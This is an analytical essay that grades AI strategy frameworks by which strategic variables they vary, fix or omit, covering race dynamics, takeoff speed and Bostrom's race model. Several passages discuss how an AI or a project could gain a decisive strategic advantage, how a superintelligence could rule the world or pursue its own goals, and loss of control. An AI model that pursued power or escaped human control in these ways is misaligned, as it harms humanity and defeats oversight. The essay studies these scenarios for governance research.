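# Which strategic variables AI strategy frameworks include and which they leave out

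## What a strategic variable is and how to tell whether a framework uses it

AI strategy is the study of how governments, companies and other actors should handle the arrival of very powerful AI. A framework is any published text that derives advice or scenarios about advanced AI from stated conditions. Frameworks often contradict one another, and much of the disagreement arises because their authors differ in which conditions they vary and which they take for granted.

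Two American frameworks disagree on whether the United States should run a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States and its allies must build it first, with time to spare (*The Free World Must Prevail*), and expects the government to take charge and the leading laboratories to merge into a national effort (*The Project*). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) advises against such a project, arguing that China could watch it by satellite and would sabotage it before it succeeded. It recommends that the great powers deter one another from seeking an AI monopoly.

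Both sides agree that a country holding superintelligence alone could dominate the rest, but they reason from different features of the world. Aschenbrenner reasons from the size of the American lead. He knows that rivals will want to disable each other's computing clusters, but he treats protection against this as one more job for the project. Hendrycks and colleagues reason from how easily a rival can break a project, and they doubt that anyone can protect one. They write that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that burying it would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff. Their advice would change if projects became much harder to break. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on sabotage that stops short of war. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects become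 very resistant to such sabotage, only the threat of missile attack remains and the standoff becomes dangerously unstable.

In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 report for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas calls strategic variables "strategic parameters" and defines them as "features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature" of the problem of governing advanced AI. They determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial, so people who disagree about strategy often do so because they disagree about the parameters. Maas sorts them into technical parameters (such as when advanced AI arrives), deployment parameters (who builds it) and governance parameters (which policy instruments work), and he uses the same categories to organize his literature review of the field.

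A strategic variable is a feature of the world whose value can change which AI strategy is best. Goals are not strategic variables, since two people can agree about every variable and still give different advice because one of them cares more about American power. Actions are not strategic variables either, but the two are easy to confuse because some actions work by changing a variable. Maas calls the tools that powerful actors can use "levers". For example, tightening security at a laboratory is a lever that changes how easily a spy can steal from it, which is a variable.

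### Lead size, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance

Authors who ask whether a country should act alone or cooperate often turn to three variables.

Lead size is how far the front-runner is ahead of the next developer, usually measured in months. A long lead lets the front-runner slow down without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner thinks safety may require a six-month delay in the middle of the most dangerous period. A country two years ahead could accept that delay, but one with only a two-month lead would lose first place.

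Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It determines how much a month's lead matters. Hendrycks and colleagues consider AI systems that automate all AI research and make it ten times faster. At that pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old rate. If takeoff is fast enough, even a short lead may become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

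A fast takeoff also weakens treaties. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash program by one side would not have overturned the balance. Aschenbrenner argues that an AI treaty would lack this margin of safety, since a side that cheated could be too far ahead to catch within months. But a fast takeoff also makes racing more dangerous, because developers have less time to notice that a system is going wrong. So two people who expect a fast takeoff can still disagree about whether to race, depending on which danger they think is worse.

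The offense–defense balance is whether a technology makes attack or defense easier. If attack is easier, even a weak actor with the technology can do great harm, and the leading powers have a shared reason to restrict it. If defense is easier, spreading the technology makes everyone safer. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend spreading defense-dominant technology widely and restricting technology that is both catastrophic and offense-dominant. They put engineered pathogens in the restricted class because a pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a cure. Attacks on power grids and water systems also belong there, since operators may leave old software unrepaired for years. The balance can differ between targets, and a web browser that gets frequent updates is easier to defend. By their account, people who favor releasing powerful models openly believe that AI mostly helps the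 defender. Much of the disagreement over open release is therefore about whether AI favors attack or defense.

### The other fifteen variables

The full checklist has 18 variables. These are the remaining 15:

- Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level of ability, and they limit which preparations anyone can finish.
- Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make powerful AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.
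- The number of near-peer developers is the count of companies or states close enough to the front-runner to overtake it or match it soon.
- Ease of copying or theft covers both imitating a rival's methods and stealing its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, since whoever copies the weights has the model.
- Verification capacity is the ability to check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, without which, Hendrycks and colleagues write, a treaty to halt development would be "toothless".
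- The rival's intentions include whether it is racing at all and what it would do with a victory.
- The leader's trustworthiness is the likelihood that whichever company or government gets there first would use its power with restraint.
- Warning shots are harmful but survivable AI incidents that change what decision-makers believe.
- Public consent is whether the people who must live with a strategy accept it.
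- Government control over developers runs from private development with minimal oversight, which is how Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes current practice, to the state-run American project that she analyzes.
- Allies and third countries can supply chips and money, and some have influence as hosts of negotiations, as the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.
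- Capital and energy are the money, chips and electricity that training requires, and Aschenbrenner expects electricity to limit the largest American clusters more than chips will.
- Economic disruption is job loss and other upheaval from automation, on a scale that affects what governments can do.
- Political will is whether leaders are ready to pay the price of the strategy that someone recommends to them.
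- AI systems may be actors with interests of their own, and RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* contains the prediction that nation-states will have to work with AI-enabled machines as "another set of actors".

Some of these variables are closely related but distinct. Leaders can have the political will for a project without public consent, as when a president wants one that voters reject. Alignment difficulty is an engineering question about control, whereas treating AI systems as actors raises further questions, such as whether people could bargain with them or would owe them anything.

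### The four grades

For each variable, a framework gets one of four grades: axis, fixed, mentioned or absent.

A variable is an axis when the advice or the outcome varies with it. Lead size is an axis in *The Free World Must Prevail* because Aschenbrenner describes different outcomes for a long lead and a short one. With a lead of about two years, the democracies can slow down when they need to and offer China a deal once their victory is clear. With two months, they have no margin for safety and race through the most dangerous stage.

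A variable is fixed when the advice depends on one assumed value. *Situational Awareness* fixes timelines. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner assumes a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and his advice is urgent because of those dates. Kannegieter (2024) objected in the legal and security publication Lawfare that the assumptions behind such an early arrival need more scrutiny. The economist Antonin Korinek made timelines an axis by planning for three cases: artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people across cognitive work) in about five years, AGI in about twenty, and business as usual.

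An author mentions a variable without using it when the variable does not affect the advice. For example, Aschenbrenner writes that a lot depends on "key warning shots", but he does not work out what should change if they come late or never, and he expects the government project either way.

Public consent is absent from both of these chapters. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, but he does not ask whether the public would accept the race or the project.

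Authors can also depend on a value they never state. In the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) write that every confident policy argument about AI rests on "hidden assumptions". A value that stays entirely hidden is graded "absent", because the reader has nothing in the text to check. The grade does not indicate whether the omission does any harm.

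No framework could use all 18 variables as axes, because even with two values each they give 262,144 combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, says people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most about four to six variables, and larger lists need other methods. Considering the variables one at a time is easier but can mislead. A planner who looks only at timelines might prefer AGI to arrive later, then prefer it to arrive earlier after learning that alignment is easy.

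Scenarios need a slightly different reading because they describe events instead of giving advice. Convergence Analysis defines a scenario as a combination of parameters set to particular values, so a variable is an axis if the story, or the set of stories, branches on it. The variable is fixed if every branch needs it to have the same value, and mentioned if it is only background. A story with one plot and one ending has no axes, even if its author had many variables in mind.

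Sullivan and Feldman build eight worlds from three yes-or-no questions: whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, a race by China might push Washington to consider a new Manhattan Project, while restraint by China would allow a more measured pace of development. The rival's intentions are therefore a variable in this framework. A RAND report on AGI also has eight scenarios, which differ in how centralized development is and in who gains power. Centralization is a condition, and the closest item on the checklist is the number of near-peer developers. Who gains power is an outcome of each scenario, so it gets no grade.

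### Givens and choices

Some variables are beyond anyone's control. If alignment is hard, governments can fund research on it, but they can't make it easy. Other variables depend on decisions, and Convergence Analysis gives the example of whether international safety standards exist. It adds that "a rigid parameter for one actor might be a lever for another".

For example, Sullivan and Feldman note that Washington makes it harder or easier for China to catch up by tightening or loosening export controls on chips. The difficulty of catching up is therefore partly an American choice, and Beijing largely has to plan around it. Whether China races is Beijing's choice, which Washington has to plan around but can also influence. Beijing will decide partly by judging how fast AI is moving and how hard it is to catch up, and American policy affects both.

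An author's view of what is open to choice can shape a framework as much as the variables do. Aschenbrenner regards a government takeover of the American AI effort as inevitable, and he calls its timing, its competence and which countries join "free variables". An official in Washington can act on all of these and may therefore use the framework as a plan, while an engineer at a laboratory can act on hardly any and may only be able to read it as a forecast.

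### Limits of the method

Deciding whether a framework uses a variable takes judgment, and graders will disagree about some cases. For example, Aschenbrenner concedes in one sentence that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. A generous grader could count timelines as an axis of his framework because his advice changes with them. The stricter reading is more convincing because he plans only for faster development.

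The frameworks also have different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues propose policy, Aschenbrenner describes the main claim of *The Project* as a prediction, and the RAND scenarios are meant to stimulate policymakers' thinking. A row of "absent" grades does not by itself make a framework worse. For example, a company planning its own safety research can reasonably leave out third countries. Convergence Analysis points out that there is no one correct checklist, because the right set of variables depends on the scope of the work.

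The sample is mostly in English and mostly American or British, which is a serious gap because China is one of the two leading powers in AI. Material for a wider comparison exists. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) analyzes more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in their original languages to find common ground on risks and governance. A wider sample might change the checklist as well as the grades. For example, *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal from Fudan University in Shanghai, raises the question of how the Global South can gain more power to set the agenda. This checklist puts that question under "allies and third countries", a label that describes most of the world from the position of a leading power.

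## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the first model of an AI race

Ten years before Aschenbrenner contrasted a two-year lead with a two-month one, Bostrom (2014) worked out in *Superintelligence* when a lead in AI becomes large enough to be decisive. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He thought human-level AI was somewhat likely this century but gave no more specific date. He wanted to know how fast a machine would improve beyond that level, and whether one project, or the machine itself, would end up ruling the world.

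### How fast a machine could improve

Bostrom's takeoff starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the usual information and software to hand. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. The speed in between is a ratio:

*rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the skilled design work aimed at making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that work, so when it is high, a lot of effort achieves little. Bostrom gives no units for either quantity and calls the expression qualitative, but it still shows that a takeoff can be fast even if the problem doesn't get easier, as long as effort grows quickly enough.

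Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. Programmers might lack one key insight, and finding it could carry a system from well below human ability to well above it. A machine that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. The owners of a human-level program could also run it on more computers. If plenty of computing power already exists when the software starts to work (a "hardware overhang"), they can run vast numbers of copies at great speed.

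Optimization power would probably rise as well. At first, human engineers do nearly all the work, and a promising project attracts more of them. Eventually the system may reach what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, each gain in the system's ability increases the effort it can put into the next one.

In one of Bostrom's examples, steady outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months the system is a thousand times more capable.

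These figures are illustrative, and Bostrom concedes that nobody knows how recalcitrance would behave near the human level. The first human-level machine might need supercomputers too expensive to replicate. He still considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to this chapter for an online reading group, calls the argument one of the most controversial in the book, and its author doubts that it holds.

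A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives governments time to train experts, try out policies and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can use existing institutions but don't have time to build new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations people made beforehand.

### When six months is enough

Bostrom estimates that the nearest follower trailed the leader by 1 to 60 months in six twentieth-century military and space technologies, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, so a six-month lead is not unusual.

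If a project has a six-month lead and the takeoff lasts a week, it reaches strong superintelligence more than five months before its rival's machine reaches human level, and the rival has no means of resisting. If the takeoff instead lasts 30 years, with capability doubling every 18 months, six months is a third of a doubling, so the leader is about 26 percent more capable than the rival. That is a useful advantage, but it is hard to see how anyone could dominate the world with it.

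Bostrom's own example falls between these. A takeoff lasts one year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The follower starts six months after the leader, so their takeoffs overlap for six months. But the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could make permanent by disabling its competitors.

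The gap grows because progress accelerates after the crossover. Bostrom puts a single project on his 18-month curve, but a second can be added six months behind it. Before the crossover, that lead again makes the leader 26 percent more capable. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, the rival has improved less than fourfold. The leader is then more than 250 times as capable as the rival, although its lead is still six months.

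All this assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Imitation usually helps the follower, but Bostrom suggests that it helps less when the gap is large, just as a cyclist who falls too far behind loses the shelter of the rider in front. A distant follower may not understand the leader's advances or have the technology to use them. An AI system that runs its own research also has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, though Bostrom adds in a note that a thief could carry off an early self-improving AI on a portable memory device.

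A group that has a strategic advantage may not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world, although some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, favored threatening a first strike. According to Bostrom, human organizations hold back because they dislike large gambles, they are unsure how a takeover would end, and the conspirators have to fear one another. A war of conquest would also have been horribly destructive. He expects these restraints to weaken if the holder of the advantage is a superintelligent AI, or if a technological lead makes it possible to disarm everyone else without bloodshed.

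### Could a slower takeoff still have one winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a gradual takeoff could also give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that AI will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. During and after the Industrial Revolution, Kokotajlo thought, a country 30 years ahead of the others in technology could have conquered them. At AI's faster pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and technology companies often have leads of that size.

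He later found a mistake in this reasoning, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo 2021). A project's lead can be measured in ideas or in time. If a project has 300 more ideas than its rival and the rival gains 100 a year, it is three years ahead. Once the rival gains 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Faster progress therefore shortens the front-runner's lead as well as the lead it would need for conquest.

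How much the lead shrinks depends on where progress comes from. If every project keeps its discoveries to itself, the leader stays the same number of months ahead. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also speeds up its rivals, the lead shrinks sharply. In that case, Kokotajlo writes, holding a three-year lead through the takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

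Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thinks a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not expect a company to do so. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight its government if it can gain control of that government, for example through lobbying enhanced by AI.

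Kokotajlo's disagreement with *Superintelligence* is partly about terms. Kokotajlo calls a takeoff of several years gradual, while Bostrom calls it moderate and thought a moderate takeoff could easily end with or without a single winner. Kokotajlo's substantive correction is that takeoff speed and lead size are not enough to predict which will happen, because the outcome also depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself and can keep secret.

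### Timing, hardware and cooperation

Near the end of the book, Bostrom considers which developments to speed up and which to slow down. He mostly reasons from an "impersonal" standpoint, which gives future people the same weight as people alive today. This makes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, very important. If you care mainly about people alive today, you have more reason to hurry, since nearly all of them will die within a century unless technology saves them. The choice between these standpoints can reverse the advice, but it gets no grade because it concerns goals.

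Order of arrival matters because a superintelligence could protect people from advanced nanotechnology, but not the other way around. If superintelligence comes first, humanity faces one of these dangers instead of both, which is a reason to hurry. But a later arrival gives researchers more time to work out how to control a superintelligence, and Bostrom finds this a strong reason for delay. Both order of arrival and timelines are therefore axes in his framework, although only timelines are on the checklist.

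Bostrom also asks whether computer emulations of human brains should come before other AI. If a front-runner had a six-month lead and its emulations ran 100,000 times faster than people, the emulations could have 50,000 years of subjective time to work on safety. But humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, and research on emulation might instead produce a poorly understood, brain-inspired AI. He recommends this route mainly to people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI and not much worried about the other problems.

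Bostrom also treats the size of the hardware overhang as a variable, and it belongs under capital and energy on the checklist. If chips improve quickly, more computing power is likely to be available when the first human-level program is written, which makes the takeoff faster. Small projects can also compete more easily with large ones, and large projects may be less likely to cut corners on control or pursue selfish aims. Bostrom tentatively concludes that faster hardware progress is undesirable, though he sees little that anyone can do about it.

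A race dynamic exists when a project fears that another will overtake it. The rival doesn't have to be real. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed Germany might be close. A state that is losing the race might attack the leader's project, and a leader who expects this might attack first. Bostrom thinks most of the harm would come from developers spending less on safety to save time. The race itself is an outcome, so it isn't graded, but several conditions that make it worse are axes, including the number of competitors and how far their aims conflict.

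Collaboration, his main remedy, is an action, so it gets no grade either. Its feasibility depends partly on monitoring. Checking that nobody is working on AI is hard, because someone can do useful research with a personal computer. If monitoring fails, countries can still pool their resources in a joint project large enough to outrun small, secret ones. They would need to trust one another, however. Bostrom recalls that when Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

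The best time to agree is early, while nobody knows who will win and everyone has a reason to want the gains shared. But few governments will sign a treaty about a technology they don't yet take seriously, and a joint project might bring superintelligence sooner. Bostrom therefore suggests starting with a moral norm that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. Companies could also promise to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. This promise costs them almost nothing now because hardly any firm expects to make that much.

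### Racing to the Precipice

The book's account of racing draws on a mathematical model that Bostrom built with two colleagues. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four variables:

- The number of teams is *n*.
- The weight of capability against safety is μ (the Greek letter mu). Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, whereas full precautions always cost 1 point. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race. When it is small, cutting corners does.
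- Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team does not care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information has three levels. Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; or only their own; or everyone's.

Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

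In the case without information, a team that lowers its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* times *e*. But the team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and if it does, its lower safety level makes a disaster more likely. The benefit and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), and teams take full precautions if μ/(*en*) is 1 or more.

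Their formulas for the three levels of information give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the top row, two hostile teams that know nothing about their abilities take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team sees that it can win only by taking fewer precautions, and it sometimes wins because the other team is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader then sets its safety level at its margin over the runner-up divided by *e*, the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a margin of 0.3 means a 70 percent risk of disaster, and a margin of 1 means no risk.

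Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that the models are "unequivocal" about information being bad, but the original paper qualifies this. Total ignorance is always the safest of the three cases, but when enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, as in the bottom row. Bostrom also writes that more competitors raise the risk in every scenario, but the paper includes an exception. When teams know only their own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five. The risk is lower with five because only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

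In the model's safest case, a team does not know its own ability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The case becomes less realistic as developers learn more about both. The model gives no reason to oppose inspections that check whether developers are taking precautions, since the dangerous information in it concerns capability. In practice, though, it may be hard to inspect precautions without revealing capability. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that reduces enmity.

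Bostrom's later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers what happens if developers share their source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals. He expects the short-term effects to be mostly good, but worries that in the longer term openness could make a race worse, with competitors accepting more existential risk to get ahead. Publishing the leader's methods helps the runner-up more than the leader, who already has them, so the gap narrows and the leader can't delay as long for safety without being overtaken. This happens only if the runner-up can understand the published methods, and Bostrom notes that firms do open research partly to gain the skill to keep up with the state of the art.

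The race model suggests treating the kinds of openness differently. Sharing capabilities gives teams the information that can make them reckless. Sharing safety techniques could reduce how much precautions slow a team down, which has the same effect as raising μ. A higher μ does not increase the risk in any of the three cases.

### What the two works vary, fix and leave out

| Variable | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Armstrong and colleagues |
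|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Axis | Axis, as a margin in capability |
| Takeoff speed | Axis | Fixed: only first place counts |
| Offense–defense balance | Mentioned | Absent |
| Timelines | Axis | Absent |
| Alignment difficulty | Fixed: control is hard | Fixed: full precautions always work |
| Number of near-peer developers | Axis | Axis |
| Ease of copying or theft | Axis | Absent |
| Verification capacity | Axis | Absent |
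| The rival's intentions | Axis | Axis, as enmity |
| The leader's trustworthiness | Axis | Absent |
| Warning shots | Mentioned | Absent |
| Public consent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Government control over developers | Axis | Absent |
| Allies and third countries | Mentioned | Absent |
| Capital and energy | Axis, through hardware | Absent |
| Economic disruption | Mentioned | Absent |
| Political will | Mentioned | Absent |
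| AI systems as actors | Fixed: they may pursue their own goals | Absent |

Some of these grades are debatable. Alignment difficulty changes Bostrom's advice about brain emulation, but the rest of his program assumes that control is hard, so "fixed" describes this variable better. Government control counts as an axis because he thinks small groups of activists can achieve the most while states are not paying attention, and he advises them to plan mainly for that case.

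The two works make opposite assumptions about alignment. Bostrom fears that a careful developer could still lose control of its machine, whereas in the race model any team can make its AI perfectly safe by accepting a lower score. The model therefore isolates the danger from competition, and it would underestimate the total risk if nobody knew which precautions work.

Two of the model's four variables, information about rivals and the weight of capability against safety (μ), are not separate items on the checklist. Verification capacity does not cover information about rivals, since a team can know a rival's capability even when there is no agreement to verify. Alignment difficulty does not cover μ, which determines how much a team gains in the race by neglecting safety.

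Bostrom touches on every variable in the checklist, but the ones that depend on ordinary politics rarely change his advice. He discusses whether a small catastrophe might frighten people into preparing, but he neither endorses the idea nor plans for it. He notes that many people never consented to the danger and concludes that they deserve a share of the benefits, but he does not work out what a project should do if they refuse consent. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the public. In their model, a disaster counts only through its effect on the competing teams.

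## Research agendas and long lists of variables

Bostrom and his co-authors based their advice on a few variables. Other writers have tried to collect the variables first, either as questions for researchers or as material for scenarios. Some of these lists are very long, and one allows more than 15 million combinations. Few of these writers have turned their lists into a strategy.

### Dafoe's three clusters

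Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) set out a research agenda for a field he thought scholars were largely ignoring. Dafoe, a political scientist, worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom. He divided the field into three clusters and compared them to parts of planning a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which limit what anyone can build. AI politics is like what the city's developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. Ideal governance is like the master plan they would choose if they could cooperate.

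Dafoe opens the technical cluster with takeoff speed, because other research depends on it. If most of AI's transformative abilities arrive at the same moment, there is little point in studying their order. He then asks whether new abilities will favor defense. He calls a technology defense-biased if attacking costs relatively more than defending, for a given goal. He distinguishes this from "destruction-biased" technology, which makes it easy to destroy things of value but perhaps hard to seize them. The distinction matters because a weapon that only destroys is of little use to a state that wants territory but may suit a terrorist group.

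He also breaks alignment difficulty down by cost. In the easy case, preventing a catastrophe adds 1 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a system. In the medium case it adds 10 to 100 percent, and in the hard case more than 100 percent. In the medium case, companies may already have good reasons to pay, or may acquire them after a few accidents that the world survives. But competition for profit and power could also leave developers too impatient to get safety right.

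This is one of the few places where Dafoe says how advice should change. If safety reduces performance only slightly, and small gains in performance bring little extra money or power, the world can probably manage without radical new institutions. If either effect is large, it may need more extreme solutions. Similarly, teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues take more risks when cutting corners decides who wins.

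The politics cluster covers firms, publics and states. Dafoe expects a few firms to capture much of the value from AI, and countries without an AI industry to worry about being shut out. He treats the public as a force that governments may fail to control. For example, American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade Americans that the satellite was not very significant, but public alarm changed American technology policy within months. Dafoe thinks domestic politics generally matters less if AI with general reasoning ability arrives within ten years.

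Dafoe asks whether a small lead makes a race between states more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that it does when every team's capability is public. But Dafoe cites a model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. This is a gap in the argument for a long lead, and Dafoe leaves it to later researchers.

He goes further on agreements to avoid a race. He conjectures that states are more likely to cooperate when:

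- they see a strong shared interest in a deal
- they already trust each other
- they agree on what compliance would mean
- they can check compliance easily and quickly
- being cheated would do limited harm, for example because defense is easy or a cheater would need a long time to get ahead
- they have little to gain from cheating

In 2018, Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other technologies on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because relations between China and the West were fairly cooperative by the standards of earlier arms races. Anyone can repeat this assessment with current values. The list connects several variables to an outcome, but Dafoe doesn't say how the conditions trade off, such as how much verification could make up for a lack of trust.

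### The possible hegemon

Dafoe also considers whether one side could end a race by winning it, or by stabilizing the world on its own. He refers readers to the ideal-governance cluster for what properties would be desirable in a "candidate world hegemon", a power that could dominate the rest.

That cluster deals more broadly with how to keep a powerful governing institution from being captured by a dictator or used by a majority to oppress everyone else, and it does not mention the hegemon again by name. Dafoe lists familiar safeguards, including elections, independent courts, divided powers and federalism. He also says that an international AI coalition would need to reassure its member countries' publics that it was well governed and convince outsiders that it was not a threat.

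All of this is relevant to whether the leader can be trusted. However, Dafoe does not say which safeguards would still work on a government with a decisive strategic advantage, or what other countries should do if the likely winner has none of them. He calls this cluster the least developed part of his agenda.

The main criticism of the agenda is that most of its sections are lists of questions. Dafoe touches on all 18 variables in the checklist, which few authors do, but he usually doesn't say what should follow from a variable's value. For example, he asks how much it matters whether the leader has a large margin, is based in a particular country or is governed in a particular way, but he answers none of these questions. He warns readers not to expect strong advice about what to prioritize and says this is deliberate, because he wants researchers with different skills to spread across the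 field. That is a reasonable aim for a research agenda, but a government could not use the result as a plan.

### Four scenarios instead of three clusters

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort about 400 research questions by scenario. For each scenario, they ask what would make it viable, what its main difficulties are and what a successful end would look like. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began with technical research on AI safety and now focuses more on policy.

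In the "Light-Touch" scenario, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In the "US National Project", Washington races to build superintelligence and take control of AI development worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers hold AI back by threatening to disrupt one another's projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use them. Barnett and Scher favor this last path and rate the risks as follows:

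| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher chose these scenarios by asking how governments might respond to advanced AI. They drew partly on other people's proposals and left out responses they considered very unlikely. The scenarios therefore differ mainly in what governments do. Government control over developers varies, but most other conditions that might make one response better than another stay the same.

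Barnett and Scher list their assumptions in an appendix. They assume that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive within years or decades, and that AI will go from roughly human level to superhuman in less than a decade, perhaps much faster. They also assume that alignment is hard, that defensive technology often can't keep up with attackers, and that China will respond to an American project. These assumptions fix five variables on the checklist: timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty, the offense–defense balance and the rival's intentions.

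The ratings depend heavily on these values. Barnett and Scher assume that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will probably lose control of it, so a Chinese victory is about as bad as an American one. If alignment were easy, the risk of losing control would fall in every scenario, and who won would matter a great deal. Someone who trusted the American government might then prefer the National Project. Barnett and Scher accept that their plans would change if their assumptions were badly wrong, but they give only one set of ratings.

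Barnett and Scher's method does have an advantage over Dafoe's, because tying each variable to a scenario makes clear why it matters. Dafoe asks whether the size of the lead matters, whereas Barnett and Scher ask how to measure the American lead, because the National Project fails without one. They also work out that a sabotage standoff requires laboratories secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, but not so secure that rival states can't watch the work and disrupt it.

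Political will is an axis in their framework. They think there is too little of it for a halt today, so they advise governments to build the off switch first, which would keep a halt possible. They argue that people who doubt the danger of misaligned AI should support this too, since the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. If political will grows, they advise starting the halt. They admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how to resume development safely later.

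### How the combinations multiply

A more systematic approach is to list the variables, give each a few possible values and consider every combination. Each added variable multiplies the number of combinations by its number of values, so the total grows very quickly.

Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which Convergence Analysis uses as an example, has five variables. Three are technical: which input drives progress (algorithms, computing power or data), how fast AI develops and what it can do. The other two are the number of leading actors and the nature of those actors, meaning whether they are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. The last variable has six values and the others have three each, which gives:

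*3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations*

Hua and Belfield asked how well competition law would work under each value of each variable separately, which gave them 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 cases to consider instead of all 486 combinations. This makes the work manageable but hides interactions between variables. For example, how well competition law works against a single dominant actor may depend on whether that actor is a company, which is a familiar target, or a state, which is not.

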